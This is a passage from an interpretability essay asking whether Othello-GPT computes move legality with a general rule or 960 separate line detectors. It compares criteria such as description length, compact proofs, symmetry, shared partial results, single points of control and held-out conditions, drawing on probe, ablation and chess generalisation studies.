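Most of that saving comes from the concept of a straight line. Once that concept is defined, the list takes at most 1,036 bits, one for each line on the board to record whether it is included, and the same is true of any arbitrary selection of lines. Description length is therefore a poor test for missing conditions. A mechanism that lacked 90 of the 960 conditions, chosen at random, would take only about 430 more bits to describe.

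These figures measure the rule, which has a short description whatever the network does. One MLP layer of Othello-GPT has about 2.1 million weights, or 67 million bits at the usual 32 bits each, but much of this information has no effect on behaviour. For example, it takes about 19,600 bits to record the order of a layer's 2,048 neurons, but shuffling them leaves every output unchanged. Counting raw bits would therefore make almost any network look far from compact.

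The program also relies on Python's built-in integers, which let it compute "one step to the right" by addition. The network, by contrast, receives 60 arbitrary labels and has to store in its weights that e3 lies next to d3. A fair comparison would have to add the information needed to specify that geometry to the program's size, or subtract it from the size of the weights.

As far as the literature on Othello-GPT shows, nobody has published a description length for the detectors, but specifying which neuron detects which condition could easily take up most of it. Lin and colleagues found about ten pattern neurons per square. If the assignment of conditions to neurons followed no pattern, specifying it would take about 3.3 bits per condition, or 3,200 bits in total, which is already more than the program takes.

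Minimizing the number of parts is a different goal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find circuits in vision models and guarantee several kinds of minimality. A minimal circuit can still have a much shorter description. For example, any correct DNF for the legality rule needs at least 960 ANDs, but nine lines of code can generate all 960.

### Proofs as a measure of compactness

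Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure an explanation by what it lets someone prove. Running a network on every possible input establishes its accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. The method therefore penalizes both vagueness and length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers obtained by other means.

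Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend far more strongly to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. The proofs use different amounts of this explanation:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
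| Treat attention and copying separately, checking each by brute force | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

Splitting the network into its parts reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Further compression weakens the guarantee much more, and some of the proofs that need the least computation guarantee almost nothing.

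The guarantees weaken because no explanation fits a trained network perfectly. A proof has to cover the case where everything the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible, and these worst-case errors add up. The same would happen in Othello-GPT. Suppose a neuron checks whether c3 captures to the right at distance 2, and the gap between passing and failing is 1. If each of the 61 squares outside the condition can shift the neuron's input by 0.02, the shifts can total 1.22, enough to break the guarantee. If the signs of the shifts were random, the typical total would be only about 0.16, and the neuron would almost never go wrong.

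Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to an MLP, the kind of layer that contains Othello-GPT's pattern neurons. Their networks add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and give the remainder after division by 59. The main network they studied has 512 neurons in its MLP, and earlier work had checked what the layer does by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons respond to a single frequency $k$, each with its own phase $\phi$, and that the phase of a neuron's output is almost exactly twice the phase of its input. Together the neurons approximate

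$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $c$ is a possible answer. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, and the result is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. This explanation let Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error without running it on every input.

Their result matters for Othello-GPT because it shows that hundreds of neurons can look like separate detectors and still follow one formula. Describing the neurons one at a time would give a long list of phases. The formula also accounts for missing neurons, since a few gaps between rectangles only make the approximation coarser. Nobody has found such a formula for the pattern neurons, and if a line detector were missing and had no backup, the rule would miss moves that are legal only because of that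 line.

Such proofs have been difficult to scale up. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sketches how to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of many layers with a single set of features. On small story-writing models, the proofs give meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but none for a whole model, because errors from interacting features are too large. None of these works covers Othello-GPT. Its legality stage might be a suitable next case, since the rule is fully known, but a board with a filled centre has about $7 \times 10^{29}$ possible arrangements, too many to check by brute force.

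### The same computation at every square and direction

A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way. *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) writes this as $f(\mathbf{T}x) = \mathbf{T}'f(x)$ and mentions Go boards as data with this kind of symmetry. Othello's legality rule is also equivariant, since rotating the board by a quarter turn rotates the legal moves with it.

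Any exact mechanism has an equivariant output, however irregular its parts, so the output is no test. The criterion concerns the parts: whether the detector for a shifted, rotated or reflected line does the same thing as the original detector in its new place. If it does, a description of a few detectors covers them all:

| Lines that count as the same | Different line conditions |
|---|---|
| None | 960 |
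| Rotated or reflected | 128 |
| Shifted | 48 |
| Shifted, rotated or reflected | 12 |

The 12 in the last row are the six distances along a row or column and the six along a diagonal.

*Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) describes game-playing programs designed to give a pattern the same weight wherever it appears on the board and however it is turned. That can be a mistake for strategy, because a pattern near a corner may be worth more than the same pattern elsewhere, but the rule for legality is the same across the board and in every direction.

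Othello-GPT would have to learn the symmetry. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that networks can do this without help from their architecture. They trained networks with one hidden layer to combine pairs of permutations, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In the circuits they found, each neuron corresponds to a pair of points from a symmetric set, like the corners of a tetrahedron. Transforming the input moves each neuron's role to another neuron, and their combined output stays correct. The neurons are therefore approximately symmetric as a collection, though no single neuron is.

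Two earlier teams had given different explanations of the same kind of network, and Wu and colleagues could not derive a meaningful accuracy guarantee from either. With their own explanation, which used the symmetry, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five objects, in a third of the time brute force takes. For the other 55%, the explanation was presumably incomplete or the errors were too large to bound.

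For Othello-GPT, the comparison has to use board coordinates rather than raw weights, because the residual stream stores c3 and d3 along different directions. For each pattern neuron, a researcher would measure how strongly its input weights point along the "empty", "opponent" and "mover" directions for each square, then shift this profile by one column and compare it with the profile of a neuron for the shifted line. Pairs of neurons for unrelated lines would provide the baseline.

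Neurons may group conditions differently for different squares, which complicates this comparison. If one neuron covers captures from c3 to the right at distances 2 and 3, while the nearest equivalent for c4 covers distances 2 and 4, the profiles won't match even if the model handles both squares perfectly. Adding up the profiles of all neurons that promote a move, weighted by how much each raises the move's logit, would reduce the problem. A match should also be harder to find under quarter turns because they swap the two colours in the centre, so the training games are symmetric only under half turns and reflections in the two long diagonals.

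Nobody seems to have published this comparison for the legality stage. L1N421's rule does not carry over to other parts of the board, which counts against a fully symmetric network. This is little evidence about the line detectors, however, because L1N421 belongs to the board-state stage.

### Square and colour embeddings

There is better evidence of regularity in the board representation that the detectors read. An ordinary linear probe learns a separate direction for each combination of square and content, 192 in all. The probe that Lee and colleagues trained has to build them from shared parts. It turns the residual stream into a small matrix $\mathbf{B}$ and scores content $c$ on square $s$ by

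$$\ell_{s,c} = \mathbf{r}_s^{\top}\, \mathbf{B}\, \mathbf{f}_c$$

where $\mathbf{r}_s$ is the square's vector and $\mathbf{f}_c$ the content's. The vector for "opponent" is the same on every square. This probe reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe.

The saving is less impressive than it looks because part of it comes from removing redundancy in the linear probe. The probe scores three possible contents per square, but only the differences between the scores matter, so two directions per square are always enough. Using two reduces the number of parameters from 98,304 to 65,536. The rest of the saving comes from giving each square a vector of 52 numbers instead of 64.

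Lee and colleagues also tested whether any compression would do as well as the new probe. They compressed the trained linear probe with a standard method that keeps only its most important directions. With the same number of parameters as the new probe, it reached 85% accuracy, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the new probe, because they trained it for accuracy at its reduced size but compressed the linear probe after training.

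The square vectors themselves are more informative. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to neighbouring squares on the board, and most of the others belong to squares in the same row, column or diagonal. The number of rows and columns between two squares explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are ($R^2$), compared with 24% for a control probe that read artificial random codes for the same boards and 3% for one that read boards with randomly coloured squares. So the network has learned a good deal of the board's geometry. Lee and colleagues could also change its predicted moves correctly by editing its internal board through their probe.

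This structure is in the input to the legality rule, not in the rule itself. A flat list of 960 detectors could use such a representation just as a scan could, and Lee and colleagues say they did not study how the structure relates to the network's mechanisms. Regular square vectors would make regular detectors easier to build. If one fixed transformation turned the vector for any square into the vector for the square to its right, it could also turn a detector for c3 into a detector for d3. But nearby squares can have similar vectors without such a transformation existing.

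### Partial results that several squares use

In the scan form, c3, b3 and a3 can all use one partial result, the run of opposing discs from d3 to one of the mover's discs, while the flat form checks each move separately. Three versions of row 3 separate the two, with M for the mover, O for the opponent and a dot for an empty square:

| Row 3 | Capturing move | Flat form uses | Scan form uses |
|---|---|---|---|
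| `...OM...` | c3 | c3's condition at distance 2 | the run from d3 |
| `..OOM...` | b3 | b3's condition at distance 3 | the run from d3, extended by c3 |
| `.OOOM...` | a3 | a3's condition at distance 4 | the run from d3, extended by c3 and b3 |

Training a linear probe to detect the run from d3 would be a misleading test, because a weighted sum of facts about single squares can check a whole line of squares exactly. The probe could therefore find the run in a clean board representation even if the network never computed it. The researcher would first have to erase the activation directions that encode the board, then look for the run in what remains.

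Even then, a sum of ordinary line detectors could reveal the run, because if c3 is empty and its detector is active, the run must be there. The informative boards are those where no move can use the run, such as `..MOM...`, where the mover already has a disc on c3. A flat mechanism doesn't need to represent the run on such a board, but a scan computes it anyway.

An ablation would be more convincing. A researcher would find neurons that support c3 on the first board in the table, switch them off, and measure the logits for b3 and a3 on the other two boards. The logits for all three moves should fall if the neurons carry a shared partial result, but those for b3 and a3 should not change if the neurons compute only c3's own condition.

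Existing searches could not have determined whether the legality computations for different squares share partial results. Lin and colleagues discarded neurons whose conditions belonged to more than one square, which would remove the neurons that a shared partial result produces. Singh and colleagues' ablations compared two directions from the same square, so they did not test whether two squares behind the same run depend on the same neurons.

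Their decision trees could help, though. A neuron that detects the run from d3 would have a rule such as "d3 is the opponent's and e3 is the mover's", with no test for an empty square. A neuron for one of c3's conditions needs that test, unless another part of the network does it. Sorting the 913 well-described neurons in layer 5 by whether their rules test for an empty square would give a list of candidates, but some of them probably track recent flips instead.

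A full scan seems unlikely because it needs six steps after the board is complete. Limited sharing is still possible. Layer 5 could detect the far ends of the longest lines and pass them to layer 6, which would save some neurons but add one step.

### One point of control

A mechanism has one point of control for the rule if editing a single component changes what counts as legal at every square. In the Python program above, changing `R(2,8)` to `R(3,8)` means that every move must trap at least two discs in a line. Making the same change in the flat form means deleting all 304 conditions at distance 2.

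The closest experiment comes from Chawla and colleagues, who trained networks on mixtures of two games. Their variants change different things:

| Game | When a move is legal | What happens to trapped discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | It traps opposing discs in a line | All of them flip |
| NoMidFlip | Same as Classic | Only the outermost two in the line flip |
| DelFlank | It is next to one of the mover's discs | They leave the board |

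DelFlank also starts from a different, spread-out layout. Each mixed network was trained on 20 million unlabeled games of each kind. Early in a game, the moves so far are often possible in both kinds, and the ideal prediction then weights the legal moves of each kind by how probable that kind is.

In the Classic–NoMidFlip network, information about which game is being played appears mainly in the middle layers. The MLP in the fourth of the eight layers writes a signal on the squares where the two games would have different discs. One attention head in the fifth layer passes the signal on, and that layer's MLP uses it. Removing the head's output lowered the network's preference for the correct game by 1.77 on the probe's scale, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in the layer.

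Chawla and colleagues then pushed these three components towards one game or the other on move lists that fit both. They considered the moves legal in only one of the games and measured the share of their total probability that went to Classic moves. This share was 48% without intervention, rose to 68% when they pushed towards Classic, and fell to 1% when they pushed towards NoMidFlip. Pushing the next most important head in the same way had no effect.

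A single mechanism thus selects between two sets of legal moves for the whole board. But Classic and NoMidFlip have the same legality rule, and their legal moves differ because different discs have flipped. The switch can therefore select between two histories of the board without altering the test for a capture, so one legality stage could serve both games. This sharing is plausible because probes trained on either game's boards could edit the other's almost equally well, although Chawla and colleagues did not examine the line detectors.

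DelFlank does change the legality rule, and pushing the fifth layer, in the middle of the network, towards DelFlank had practically no effect. Pushing the second or third layer achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement in predicting DelFlank moves early in the game and about 30% by move 30. A push in the second layer also made the network's internal DelFlank board more accurate, raising the share of squares a probe read correctly from 67.1% to 77.4%. The network seems to settle on one game early, which makes sense because random DelFlank games soon stop looking like Othello. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 in 20 million to be legal in both games at move 10.

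A network could switch between two legality rules without either rule being unified. Suppose a network has 960 separate capture detectors, all of which also read one extra direction in the residual stream. If a value of 1 along that direction lowers every detector's input by 2, one edit turns off the whole capture rule. But the detectors still share only that direction, and no edit to it can make them require two trapped discs.

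A stricter test would change what the rule requires. A researcher could fine-tune Othello-GPT on games in which a move must trap at least two discs in a line, but include only the predictions for half of the squares in the training loss. If predictions for the other squares also began to follow the new rule, the network would have a shared representation of the minimum length. If it had separate detectors, predictions for the other squares should mostly still follow the old rule, apart from side effects of the fine-tuning.

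Chawla and colleagues trained another network on Classic Othello and on a copy of it, called Iago, with scrambled names for the squares. The board directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation of the whole space raised it to 0.98, against 0.68 for random directions. Rotating the activity from a Classic game at almost any layer let the network predict the corresponding Iago moves nearly perfectly. The two representations therefore have the same shape, but the same neurons may not process both, because a neuron that reads one set of directions would not automatically respond to the rotated set.

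### Line conditions left out of training

A network with a general rule should apply it to cases it has never seen. Researchers could test this by removing some line conditions from training and checking whether the network still predicts the moves those conditions make legal.

To remove the evidence that a certain line condition makes c3 legal, the researchers would have to exclude from the loss the network's predictions on boards where that condition holds. If the game generator simply never played c3 on those boards, the network would learn that c3 is illegal there, since the training target would give it no probability. The researchers would also have to drop games in which a player moved to c3 while the condition held, because the resulting flips would show that the line captures.

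One condition makes c3 legal when it captures to the right and closes on h3, at distance 5. In a flat mechanism, no other condition trains its detector, so c3 should receive too little probability on boards where no other line makes it legal. In a scan, other captures train every part of the computation. Shorter captures from c3 train the link between c3 and the run that starts at d3, and captures from b3 and a3 that close on h3 train the run itself.

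A correct prediction could still have a less interesting explanation. One neuron can check all distances in a direction with a weighted sum. Suppose the omitted condition is the one that closes on g3. From captures that close on h3, the neuron can learn that an empty g3 breaks the line. If "empty" and "mover" lie at opposite ends of one scale in its input, it will treat the mover's disc on g3 as support for a capture, even though no capture in training closed there. Researchers could rule this out by omitting rightward captures from c3 at every distance. A network that still predicted these captures would have to draw on what it learned at other squares.

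Li and colleagues trained a copy of Othello-GPT without one of the four openings, but this is a weaker test. The model played well in games outside its training data, but the other three openings lead to so many positions that the training data probably included every common line condition.

For chess, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed whole types of position from training. Their transformer has 270 million parameters and learned from over 500 million positions to predict the move that Stockfish, a strong chess program, considered best. Nothing forces its moves to be legal. The training set excluded positions that a game can reach only by promoting a pawn, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one player on squares of the same colour. Mészáros and colleagues then counted how often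 the network's top move was legal:

| Positions | Legal top moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions and puzzles | 100% |
| Puzzles of the excluded types | 99.6% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2% |
| Starting positions with the back row shuffled | 96.5–97.0% |
| Artificial boards with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% |

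All four illegal moves in the puzzles involved pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king. These moves followed the rules for how each piece moves but broke a rule that depends on several pieces at once. The network also learned early in training to move only its own pieces, which suggests that it learned the rules in parts that it could combine.

These results are strong evidence that a transformer can apply chess rules to unusual boards, but weaker evidence that it does so with a general rule. During training, the network had seen queens, bishops and knights move from practically every square, and only the combinations of pieces were new. A separate list of moves for each piece and square would therefore pass the test. The Othello equivalent is a strange arrangement of discs, not a line condition omitted from training, and the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board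 have already tested that network on boards that no game can reach.

Two other differences favour the chess network. It receives the board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves. It also only has to produce one legal move to be scored as correct, and that measure would rarely reveal a missing line condition in Othello.

### When the criteria disagree

A mechanism can meet one criterion and fail another. All four mechanisms below would be exact once complete. The last column shows what would happen to each if training had left out one line condition.

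| Mechanism | Short description | Same at every square | Shared partial results | One point of control | Predicts the omitted condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 identical-looking detectors, each trained separately | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| The same detectors with a common off switch | yes | yes | no | only on or off | no |
| A scan whose connection strengths vary irregularly between squares | no | no | yes | no | often |
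| One table of line fillings, used for all lines | not as stored | yes | no | one filling at a time | yes, if another line has the same filling |

A short program can describe the identical detectors because they are regular, but each detector had to learn its condition separately. The irregular scan's exact weights take longer to write down because their strengths vary, but the scan can handle an omitted capture by combining runs it learned from other squares. The scan has no single place to change the minimum number of trapped discs, so a new minimum would have to be added to 304 combinations of square and direction.

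The table is an even clearer example of a mechanism that is unified but not compact. It has one yes-or-no entry per square for each of the 6,561 fillings, so it takes 52,488 bits, about twice as many as the list of 960 arbitrary ANDs. But every line on the board uses the same table, so correcting the entry for `...OOOM.` makes the move legal in all eight rows, all eight columns and both long diagonals at once. The list would need a separate correction for each line.
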